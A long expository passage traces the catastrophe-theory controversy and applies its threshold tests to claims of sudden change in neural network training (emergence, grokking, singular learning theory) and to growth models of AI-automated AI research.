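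Sussmann and Zahler had mostly looked for errors in finished models, while Smale objected to the order in which Zeeman worked. A modeller who starts from the cusp will look for two causes and two kinds of behaviour, and will usually find them, whereas one who studies prisons first may find that the important variables have nothing to do with a cusp. But Smale's advice can't be an absolute rule. Berry started from Thom's list and used it to find new patterns of light, which was possible because physicists had already studied optics deeply.

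Guckenheimer published *The Catastrophe Controversy* in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in the same year. Rosser counts it among the more balanced accounts. Guckenheimer had raised one of the earliest objections to the theory, but he also contributed to a group of letters that *Nature* printed in its defence.

### The defenders' replies

*Science* printed four letters about Kolata's article. In December 1977, *Nature* printed six under the heading "In support of catastrophe theory". The writers included Zeeman, the Warwick mathematician Ian Stewart and a group of embryologists. Berry could point to his successes in optics, but Sussmann and Zahler had criticised models of behaviour and of living things.

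The most vigorous defence of catastrophe theory came after the main dispute, in *Behavioral Science*. In 1980 Terence Oliva and Christine Capdeville accused Sussmann and Zahler of rejecting what was valuable in the theory along with its faults. Guastello followed in 1981 with a catastrophe model of how fairly employees think their organisation treats them. A satire of the critics had appeared in 1979 under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

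Oliva and Capdeville's complaint is logically sound, because a bad application doesn't discredit a theorem. But the critics doubted that anyone had a good application in the social sciences, and had never disputed the theorem itself. Defenders could answer that doubt only by producing a good application. Cobb tried to do so with his statistical method, and Guastello with his flawed regressions.

Official interest outlasted the dispute. *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications*, by Johnson and Lacher (August 1983), collected position papers on the controversy for the US Office of Naval Research. The office's psychological, mathematical and statistical programmes jointly funded the work. The navy wanted to know whether the theory could be applied to the effectiveness of organisations. The report included recommendations for further research, so its sponsors evidently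 did not consider the matter closed.

### Thom's concession

The dispute divided the theory's two main promoters. Zeeman had produced most of the quantitative studies under attack, and Thom eventually took the critics' side. According to Rosser, Thom wrote in 1983 that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He still defended a purely qualitative approach and thought people should use the theory to understand reality and classify similar situations.

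Thom gave up very little by conceding this, since he had not promised forecasts. In an essay cited in Zeeman's collection and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, he called catastrophe theory quite likely the first coherent attempt since Aristotle to give a theory of analogy. He wrote that scientists who complained that it offered only analogies were describing its proper aim. In his later book of interviews, he said he took "only a metaphor" as a compliment. He added, in a passage quoted in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), that many analogies express strict relations that mathematics can state exactly.

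Van der Waals's fluid and the buckling beam illustrate such a relation, because the density of one and the displacement of the other satisfy the same cubic equation. So in both, the range of the normal factor over which two stable states exist grows as the 3/2 power of the splitting factor, and someone who had measured this in the beam could have predicted it for the fluid. But the analogy is strict only because physicists derived each equation separately. Comparing a frightened dog to a beam allows no such prediction until someone shows that the dog's behavior also has a cusp, which requires the kind of evidence Thom thought the theory could do without.

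In *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, Boutot (1993) offered a philosophical version of this position. He admitted that the theory's practical results were limited, but argued that one should also judge it by its philosophical implications, because it heralded a science concerned more with understanding reality than with acting on it. He called the theory a modern philosophy of nature.

People can reasonably value a theory for what it explains as well as for its practical uses. Darwin's account of evolution was a great achievement long before anyone could use it to breed a better crop. But naturalists also knew what sort of fossil or island species would count against it. Boutot's defence gives no way to tell a catastrophe model that provides real understanding from one that only seems to. Many readers would probably find the war model illuminating whether or not governments behave as it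 assumes.

Thom spent his last productive years on the philosophical programme. Wildgen lists two further books, *Esquisse d'une Sémiophysique* (1988) and *Apologie du Logos* (1990), and a 1994 congress in Paris on Thom's work in philosophy, psychology, biology and linguistics. Both sides of the encyclopedia debate *Does catastrophe theory represent a major development in mathematics* quote Thom's remark that "catastrophe theory is dead". He died in October 2002.

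### Arnold's judgement

Vladimir Arnold, who did more than almost anyone to extend the mathematics Thom had started, had a very low opinion of many of its applications. In his book *Catastrophe Theory*, he wrote that papers on the subject showed a catastrophic fall in standards of rigour and novelty. He also referred to the theory's "mysticism", which Rosser connects with Thom's remarks about battling archetypes.

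Arnold illustrated the applications with a cusp model of the scientist, in which technique and enthusiasm are the controls and achievement is the state variable. When enthusiasm is low, achievement rises slowly and steadily with technique. When it is high, the surface has two sheets, one for geniuses and one for maniacs, and a scientist whose enthusiasm outruns his technique may drop suddenly from the genius sheet to the maniac sheet. Arnold commented that the faults of this model and of many like it were too obvious to need discussion. His example was only a slight exaggeration, since it has the same structure as the model of the dog.

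In his own work on singularities, he showed in 1972 that the simplest ones fall into families labelled A, D and E, which mathematicians already knew from the study of reflections. The fold corresponds to the mirror symmetries of an equilateral triangle, and the cusp to those of a regular tetrahedron. Thom's seven catastrophes are four members of the A family and three of the D family. A fifth control adds one more A, two more Ds and the first E, which gives the eleven that Casti and Michor count.

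Nobody had expected a list of ways in which hollows disappear to match a list of mirror symmetries, and mathematicians are still working out the consequences. The discovery did not depend on catastrophe theory's models of dog aggression or prison riots, so Arnold could consistently think highly of singularity theory and badly of the applications.

### What became of the theory

Rosser describes a decline in catastrophe theory that lasted through the 1980s. He points out that the attacks came before economists had worked out many of their applications of it. Models of urban slums, bank failure and currency speculation all appeared between 1979 and 1981. Szpiro's claim that the theory suddenly disappeared from the scholarly literature is therefore inaccurate.

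Varian's 1979 model, one of these late models, was perhaps the most influential in economics. Varian, whom Smale had encouraged, used a cusp to distinguish recessions from depressions. National income is the state variable and adjusts quickly, while the stock of capital changes slowly. When income is in the middle of its range, a rise makes firms invest much more, so income can settle at either a high or a low level. As firms accumulate capital, they have less reason to invest, until the high level disappears and income drops. In a recession, the surplus capital then wears out and income jumps back up. In a depression, the slump has destroyed so much wealth that households save a larger part of any extra income, so only one stable level remains and income recovers slowly.

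Unlike the war model, Varian's model has a mechanism, although its S-shaped investment curve is assumed rather than measured. Its success didn't restore catastrophe theory's reputation. Rosser wrote in 2003 that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned the theory during the previous decade, and that no ambitious young economist would dare to cite it except in ridicule or in an obscure footnote. He gives no counts of papers or citations, so this is the impression of someone who knows the field well and regrets the decline. Psychologists and ecological and urban economists remained more open to the theory.

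Attention shifted from catastrophe theory to work under new labels. In *Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos*, Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico (2002) describe how, between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, people hailed as a scientific revolution the discovery that simple laws can produce complex behaviour. "Chaos" became the popular name for much of this work. Economists could also model sudden jumps without a potential function by borrowing models of interacting particles from physics, or by building models with several equilibria, as they had been doing since the 19th century.

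In some cases only the name had gone. Ecologists and economists who study lakes often use an equation of the form

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, a is the rate at which it runs in from farms, and b is the rate at which the lake loses it. The last term is the phosphorus that mud on the lake bed releases once the water is polluted. When b is above about 0.65, pollution rises smoothly with the inflow. When b is 0.6, a clear lake turns murky as the inflow passes 0.102, and clears again only when the inflow falls below 0.090. When b is 0.5, the lake turns murky at an inflow of 0.067 and doesn't clear until the inflow stops completely. The model has a cusp, with the inflow as the normal factor and slow loss of phosphorus as the splitting factor.

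The economist Florian Wagener (2003) studied the best policy for such a lake, balancing farmers' income against clean water. For some lakes, cleaning up and giving up are equally good at a certain level of pollution, so a slightly dirtier lake calls for a completely different plan. Economists call this level a *Skiba point*. According to Rosser, Wagener never mentions catastrophe theory, but he shows that a certain kind of cusp bifurcation, described in Thom's 1972 book, guarantees a Skiba point.

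### Whether the reaction went too far

The science writer John Horgan regarded catastrophe theory as a fad. In the 1990s he grouped it with cybernetics, chaos theory and complexity theory as "the four C's", and used its fall to argue that chaos and complexity would decline too. Thom had worried in 1977 that his theory might share the fate of cybernetics.

Horgan was right about the publicity, and Rosser also says there was a fad and an intellectual bubble. But a fad can still contain something of value, and Horgan's comparison doesn't show how much this one did. Catastrophe theory left behind Berry's optics and a large body of pure mathematics, along with a long list of social models that hardly anyone now uses.

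Rosser thinks the backlash against catastrophe theory went too far. His best evidence is that mathematicians, who had been less excited about the theory at first, never came to despise it. He also argues convincingly that critics rejected Zeeman's stock market model for a bad reason. He is less convincing about how much economists lost. If they could study crashes and polluted lakes using models with several equilibria and no mention of Thom, then abandoning the name did little harm to the research. The clearest loss was in statistics, because economists who avoided the theory also neglected Cobb's method, which would have let them test for two stable states. They probably would not have found many cases, given how the cusp model later performed on stock prices.

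Rosser thinks the theory's reputation should recover to a fair level. But its applications range from lasers to prison riots, so a single judgment of the whole theory makes little sense. It is better to evaluate each model separately, using the same questions.

### Five checks for a threshold model

The arguments on both sides suggest five questions to ask about any model that predicts a sudden change.

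1. Does a mechanism yield the threshold? The modeller should be able to name the processes that hold the system in its present state, measure them separately, and calculate where they will give way. If the threshold comes only from records of past jumps, there is little reason to expect it to stay in the same place when conditions change.

2. Did someone measure the controls independently of the outcome? Ideally an experimenter sets them. When nobody can, the modeller should fix the formula for each proxy before looking at the outcomes, and check that the outcome doesn't itself alter the proxy.

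3. Does the model beat a smooth rival? The rival should be a steep curve, such as the logistic, rather than a straight line. The fairest comparison uses data that neither model has been fitted to.

4. Does the jump survive a change of scale? A thermometer that showed only "fever" or "no fever" would turn any slow rise in temperature into a jump. Smoothly stretching a scale can't create or remove a real break, but it can make a gentle curve look steep or, as with the puzzle times, remove a peak. Hysteresis is safer evidence, because two different states under the same conditions remain different on any scale that keeps them apart.

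5. Did the model predict anything that the modeller hadn't used to build it? The jump itself seldom counts. The 3/2-power law for the range with two stable states would count, and Zeeman could have offered it as a test of his social models if he had been able to measure the controls.

The table applies these questions to four of the models in earlier sections.

| | Steel beam | Sunfish guarding nests | Gartree prison | S&P 500, 1984–2010 |
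|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism yields the threshold | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent controls | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beats a smooth rival | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Only with corrected returns |
| Survives a change of scale | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Doubtful |
| New prediction | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The sunfish model did well without a mechanism because the experimenters could set the controls themselves. A mechanism is therefore not essential for showing that a threshold exists, but it matters much more for predicting where a threshold will be under conditions not yet observed.

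Failing the checks doesn't prove a model false. Zeeman's stock market model would have failed most of them in 1977, yet later work supported its assumption about trend-following.

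## Claims of sudden change in neural network training

Neural networks should be much easier to test for thresholds than prisons or stock markets. Researchers set the controls themselves, such as network size and the amount of data. They can repeat a training run from a different random start and read every number inside the network at any moment.

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the downhill direction at each step from a small random batch of data. The loss is therefore a potential function that researchers can write down, which Zeeman never had for the dog. But a network in training is usually still moving downhill, so a sudden fall in its loss may only mean that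 it has reached a steeper part of the slope, not that a hollow has vanished.

### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Language models predict the next word or piece of a word (a *token*) in a text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that these models gain some abilities abruptly, but at random points in training rather than at a fixed model size. This finding complicates a dispute that began in 2022.

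In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They described the change as a phase transition that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with documenting over 100 such abilities. Arithmetic from a few examples, for instance, appeared in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The next smaller GPT-3 model had 6.7 billion, so there are no data between the two sizes, where the threshold should be.

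Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often produces the jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Tasks completely right |
|---|---|---|
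| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The average number of correct steps rises steadily while the share of perfect answers rises sharply. On a test of 50 tasks, a model with 0.80 accuracy on each step would probably score zero, which makes the start of the curve look flat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect in real models, where jumps in exact-match scores become smooth curves when one plots the probability of each token instead. These jumps therefore fail the check that a sudden change should survive a change of scale.

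The objection doesn't cover every case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that a continuous measure removed the jump for some abilities on the original list. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, who looked at the loss a model had reached instead of its size. They concluded that abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous measures don't remove this tipping point. The steep rise is also real for people who need all 20 steps right, though they could have predicted it by measuring accuracy per step.

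Baherwani and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by tracking the probability that a model assigned to the correct token. They used the Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. For most of training, copies of the models were saved every 1,000 steps, up to step 143,000. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right number stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. All ten runs learned the task at the two largest sizes, while some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

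All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this leap, because the leap was measured in probability, which is continuous. But a steep, continuous rise lasting a few hundred steps would also look like a leap if copies of the network were saved 1,000 steps apart.

The researchers also looked for the mechanism in the *attention heads*, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses for its prediction. They transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy of the model just after the leap to the copy just before it. This recovered most of the ability, which is strong evidence that the model had lacked it because it hadn't yet learned those patterns. The mechanism explains the leap, but it doesn't give the threshold, which is the training step at which a new run will learn the patterns.

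In an artificial task where the right attention pattern was known, nudging the attention heads towards it removed the plateau, and the network learned smoothly and almost at once. In another such task, longer inputs turned smooth learning into abrupt learning. A splitting factor in a cusp model would have the same effect by creating a second stable state. But a long plateau followed by a quick descent can occur without a second stable state if the loss landscape has a nearly level region.

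The random start can also determine whether an ability looks emergent. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained on addition. At many network sizes, their results on longer sums fell into a high cluster and a low cluster. Suppose 20% of small networks and 80% of large ones end up in the high cluster. A researcher who trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing the small network fail and the large one succeed, even though there is no critical size. The chance of success, and therefore the average over many runs, rises gradually with size.

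Two clusters under the same conditions are one of Zeeman's marks of a cusp, but random timing can produce them without two stable states. Suppose a run has the same small chance of making the leap at every step, and the average wait is 100,000 steps. About 24% of runs will not have made it by step 143,000, and they will look like a separate group even though they differ from the rest only by chance. Researchers could check this by training those runs for longer.

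### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training data early but does badly on new examples for a long time, until its performance on them rises sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, treats grokking as the best-studied case of hidden progress before a change in behaviour.

Much of this work builds on an experiment that Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 1,400. Its loss on the other pairs stayed high until about step 9,400, then fell to a low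 level by about step 14,000.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network added numbers. It represented each number as angles on a few circles and added the angles using trigonometric identities. This let them measure how well that method alone would have performed in earlier copies of the network. Its performance improved gradually during the plateau, well before the ordinary test loss fell. The late drop came as the network lost its memorised answers, which had been outweighing the correct ones.

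The internal change was therefore mostly smooth, and even the visible drop took 4,600 steps, a third of the training up to that point. In the paper that introduced grokking, Power and colleagues (2022) showed a network that memorised its training data within 1,000 steps, hardly improved on new examples before step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to master them. Their logarithmic axis compresses the final climb into about a sixth of the width between step 1 and step 1,000,000, compared with nine-tenths on a linear axis.

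Researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, so Nanda's could not have warned anyone during that first run. An account that Varma and colleagues proposed the same year did make real predictions. In their account, a part of the network that memorises competes with a part that generalises. Memorising more examples takes larger parameters, while the general method needs parameters of the same size for any number of examples. Weight decay favours whichever part needs smaller parameters, and at some size of data set both need parameters of the same size.

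If this explanation of grokking is right, a network that has already grokked should lose its ability if researchers continue training it on too few examples, and data sets near the crossover size should give only partial success. Varma and colleagues confirmed both of these new predictions. In the cusp model's terms, a network that always ends up with the more efficient method follows something like Maxwell's rule, with data set size as the control. To show a fold, researchers would also have to find hysteresis, meaning that the ability disappears at a smaller data set size than the one at which it first appears.

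Researchers have since tried to predict the length of the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for it and presents them as its first quantitative theory. A simple case suggests why such a law might exist. If weight decay alone shrinks the parameters by 0.1% a step, halving them takes about 690 steps. At 0.05% a step, it takes twice as long. So if the general method needs smaller parameters than memorising, weaker decay should lengthen the delay in proportion. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) cautions that although grokking often coincides with changes in the overall size of the parameters, it is still unclear which causes which.

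Physicists distinguish a true transition from a steep but smooth curve by varying the size of the system. A few dozen water molecules change from liquid to vapour over a range of temperatures, and that range narrows as the number of molecules grows. A smooth response stays equally wide at any size. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies this test to grokking and rejects a smooth crossover. This is a harder test than fitting one set of data better than a logistic curve does. The paper leaves the type of transition to a further test. It also cites a rival view that the network resembles cooling glass, which stiffens very slowly without switching to a new phase. On that view, the long delay in grokking would not be evidence of two stable states.

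### Singular learning theory

Like catastrophe theory, singular learning theory studies points where a landscape is unusually flat. Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistics. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) introduced a research programme based on singular learning theory that aims to detect, and if possible prevent, the sudden onset of dangerous abilities in AI systems.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't involve rolling downhill. A Bayesian calculation considers every setting of the parameters at once and weights each by how well it accounts for the data. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*. With n data points, the total weight of the settings around a particular solution is roughly e^(−F), where

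F = nL + λ log n

Here L is the solution's loss and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity. The solution with the lowest F gets most of the weight. (The full formula has smaller terms, which can matter when n is modest.)

The term λ log n comes from counting nearby parameter settings that fit almost as well as the best one. With n data points, a setting keeps substantial posterior probability if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. This includes parameters within 1/√n of the minimum if the loss there is w², and within 1/n^(1/4) if it is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom. With 10,000 data points, those distances are 0.01 and 0.1, so the range is ten times as wide for w⁴. The range shrinks as n^(−λ), so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The potential at the cusp point is also quartic.

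Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 2, and a complex one has L = 0 and λ = 10.

| Data points | F of simple solution | F of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 69 |
| 3,000 | 76 | 80 |
| 3,500 | 86 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 218 | 92 |

With little data, the posterior favours the simple solution despite its errors. The errors add up in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only as log n, so the posterior shifts to the complex solution near n = 3,200. The shift is fast, from odds of about 57 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 3,000 data points to about 110 to 1 against it at 3,500. Still, the odds change continuously as data points accumulate, and there is no hysteresis, because the posterior depends only on the data and not on its earlier values. In the terms of the cusp model, this is Maxwell's rule with a slightly gradual switch instead of an instant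 one.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction on a network with 18 parameters. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then tries to reconstruct the inputs from them. Its solutions arrange the inputs as the corners of regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. With the smaller terms included, the theory predicts that the posterior should shift from pentagons to hexagons at about n = 600 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at many values of n and found the shift between 600 and 700.

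This result is impressive because the threshold follows from a calculation, the experimenters set the control variable, and the number was a real prediction. The coefficient λ also stays the same under any smooth relabelling of the parameters, so the theory avoids the problem with units that Wagenmakers found in Cobb's method.

But nobody trains networks this way. Chen and colleagues also trained theirs with SGD, using 1,000 data points, well above the predicted threshold. They saw jumps between other arrangements, but never one from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest that this jump may be possible but very unlikely at each step, and say that transitions in training need not be related to those in the Bayesian theory. A high ridge between the solutions may be the reason, in which case SGD behaves more as the delay rule would suggest, staying in its hollow although a deeper one exists.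 The control also differs, because solutions in the Bayesian theory change as data accumulate, whereas in training the data set is usually fixed and the steps accumulate.

Grokking raises the same problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats it as a competition between solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Their nL terms are nearly equal, so the solution with the smaller λ has the lower F. The paper derives exact formulas for λ in some simple networks. This could explain why the network ends up at the general solution, but F doesn't include training time, so it can't explain why getting there takes thousands of steps.

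Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to connect singular learning theory to time. One experiment used a rule from chemistry that a reaction slows exponentially as its energy barrier rises. Some of the study's experiments recovered known scaling laws, while others departed from the theory.

Other researchers have studied the gap mathematically. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to find the solutions that the Bayesian theory favours. It covers an idealised case with very small steps, and notes that many real networks would need a separate theory because their formulas aren't smooth enough. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) develops another model of how SGD relates to Bayesian sampling.

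Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) also applied the theory to a larger network in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimating λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage. The table combines their findings with figures from the study's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024).

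| Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | First part of a circuit for copying earlier patterns |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Rest of that circuit |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing found |

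Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training from other random starts. The method has an advantage over Nanda's because it can detect a change before anyone understands the finished mechanism. But it gives weaker evidence of sudden change, since any curve that levels off now and then will yield stages, and several of the stages found here last for thousands of steps. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than in tiny ones. They also note that they have not shown a causal link between λ and what the model learns, and that existing theories of how networks develop don't explain the stage in which λ falls.

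Hoogland and colleagues cite Thom's 1972 book, together with Watanabe's work, as motivation for expecting flat points in the loss to govern development. In the first version of their paper, they say that Thom introduced the connection between singularities and the milestones in Waddington's picture of a developing embryo, and they use Thom's word "form" for features of the path a network takes in training. Chen and colleagues don't cite Thom, but they cite a textbook on catastrophe theory by Robert Gilmore. The formula for F comes from Watanabe.

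Thom's theorem wouldn't have been enough anyway, because it Classifies generic potentials, whose minima are isolated. In Chen's network, rotating a polygon leaves the loss unchanged, so each minimum belongs to a circle of equally good ones, which a slight tilt of the loss would destroy. Networks have such symmetries by construction, much as a population without measles can't produce a case on its own. Watanabe's theory is designed for these symmetries.

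### The cusp applied to language models

Two recent papers find actual cusps in equations for language models, though neither concerns the growth of abilities in training. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a trained model with about half a billion parameters. Normally, a language model chooses one token, adds it to the text and continues. Jones instead fed back an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and kept the rest of the input fixed. The controls were the temperature, which sets how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and the strength of a fixed push added to the network's internal state.

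Under some settings, this loop settles into a repeating text, such as "is it", and under others it wanders chaotically. As Jones slowly changed the push, the stable cycle met an unstable one and both vanished, which is a fold. In one region of the control plane, Jones found six cusps on the fold curves. For one setting, there is a computer-assisted proof that two different repeating texts are both stable, which is much better evidence of two stable states than two peaks in a histogram.

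Just beyond a fold, the system lingers near where the stable loop used to be. Jones calculated how long it should linger from the network's derivatives, and wrote down 48 forecasts at four new folds before running the tests. One of the two formulas came within one step in 42 cases and fell 3% to 5% short in the other six. The count is 41 using only the formula Jones had named as the main one for each round of tests. Like the calculation for the steel beam, this one starts from known equations and has no constants to adjust. But Jones says that ordinary text generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system.

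*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) concerns models that send each token to one of several subnetworks (experts). If using an expert makes the router more likely to choose it again, that expert can end up with most of the work. Near balance, the paper's equation for this process reduces to the standard cusp, and its boundary, 4μ³ = 27ε², is the same as in the worked example but in different notation. Here μ, the splitting factor, is the strength of the feedback minus the pull back towards balance, and ε is a built-in bias towards one expert. The paper derives the threshold from quantities in a simplified model. To find out whether a real router has the same threshold, engineers would have to measure those quantities in the router and then vary them.

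In 1996, Maartje Raijmakers, Sylvester van Koten and Peter Molenaar applied catastrophe theory to neural networks. They trained a small network to predict which way a balance would tip and tested whether it developed in sudden stages, as Piaget had claimed children do. Using criteria from catastrophe theory, they found no evidence of a stage transition. Their study is a useful precedent because it shows that these criteria can count against a jump.

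*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) makes a much less constrained argument. It uses the normal form of the fold to represent AI systems whose behaviour changes drastically when a control parameter passes a critical value. The mathematics shows what would happen if a deployed system had such a threshold. To apply it to a particular system, someone would first have to identify the control parameter, measure it, and show that a stable state disappears as the parameter changes.

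## Threshold models of AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed this argument in equations, and in most of these models progress becomes self-reinforcing only if a certain number exceeds 1.

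Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the best-known case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so even automated research might slow down. They argue that better software could speed up further research enough to outweigh this effect.

### The returns parameter

Let R be the cumulative research effort on AI software, and let S be the quality of that software, measured so that doubling S halves the computing power needed to do the same job. In the model, S = R^r. The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling R multiplies S by 2.3 if r = 1.2, but by only 1.7 if r = 0.8.

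While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them. Once AI does all of it, the same computers do twice as much research when the software is twice as good. R then grows at a rate proportional to S, and in suitable units

dR/dt = R^r

If R starts at 1, the solution is R = 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵ for r = 1.2 and R = (1 + 0.2t)⁵ for r = 0.8. For r = 1, R grows exponentially.

| Time | R if r = 0.8 | R if r = 1 | R if r = 1.2 |
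|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 5.38 | 7.39 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1.2, the first doubling of R takes 0.65 units of time and each later one takes 13% less than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five units. With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 0.74 units and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before, so R keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

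The two cases are hard to tell apart from early data. At time 0.5 they differ by 5%, and nobody can measure research effort that precisely. Software quality diverges sooner, reaching 3.81 in one case and 2.07 in the other at time 1, but much of that gap comes from a difference in starting speed. An observer who didn't know the starting speed would have to estimate it from the data, and two curves with the same starting speed are again only about 5% apart at first.

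### A threshold with no fold

This is a threshold model, but it has no catastrophe. Because it has a single state variable, it has a potential function, −R^(r+1)/(r+1), which slopes downward everywhere for every positive r. The system therefore has no equilibrium, so no stable state can disappear when r passes 1. The cusp, by contrast, has two stable states under some conditions.

It has no hysteresis either, because the threshold is the same in both directions. If r rose from 0.8 to 1.2 and later fell back, growth would start to speed up as r rose past 1 and start to slow down as r fell below 1, although the software would keep the improvements made in between.

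Crossing the threshold also causes no jump in R. Starting from R = 1, R becomes infinite after time 1/(r − 1), which is 5 for r = 1.2 but 100 for r = 1.01. At time 1, R is 2.70 for r = 0.99 and 2.73 for r = 1.01, so the two sides of the threshold would differ noticeably only much later. The model's closest resemblance to the cusp is what Zeeman called divergence, where a tiny early difference leads to very different outcomes.

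No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before time 5. Software running on a fixed set of chips can only be improved up to a limit, and r has to fall as the software approaches that limit. An "explosion" would then be a steep climb that levels off, and its size would depend on how far away the limit was.

### Bottlenecks in computing power and experiments

Like human researchers, AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose research depends equally on software quality and on the computing power available for experiments, so that doubling only one of them raises research output by 41%. If computing power is fixed, R grows at the rate R^(r/2), and the threshold moves from r = 1 to r = 2. With r = 1.2, R is only about 11 at time 4, instead of 3,125.

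A stricter bottleneck removes the threshold. Suppose the available computers can test ideas at no more than ten times the original rate, however good the software. With r = 1.2, growth accelerates as before until about time 1.6, when S reaches 10. After that, R grows by the same amount in every unit of time, so each doubling of S takes longer than the last, whatever the value of r. At time 5, when the original equation gives infinity, S is about 86.

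The strength of the bottleneck therefore matters as much as r, and it is hardly any better known. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. The results were inconclusive. The paper also cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This suggests that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show how much progress would slow without them.

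Some parts of AI development may also be much easier to automate than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them use 100 times less. The total computing power needed then falls by only a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result of this one-sided progress a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

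Better AI can ease these bottlenecks by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could make acceleration self-sustaining even where software feedback alone would not, but building power stations and chip factories takes longer than rewriting code.

### Estimates that fall on both sides of 1

If software quality and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which gives r = 1, exactly at the threshold of the simple model. Their table of earlier estimates shows how easily this result could change. The values of r below assume that research effort triples each year.

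| Yearly software progress | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.10 |

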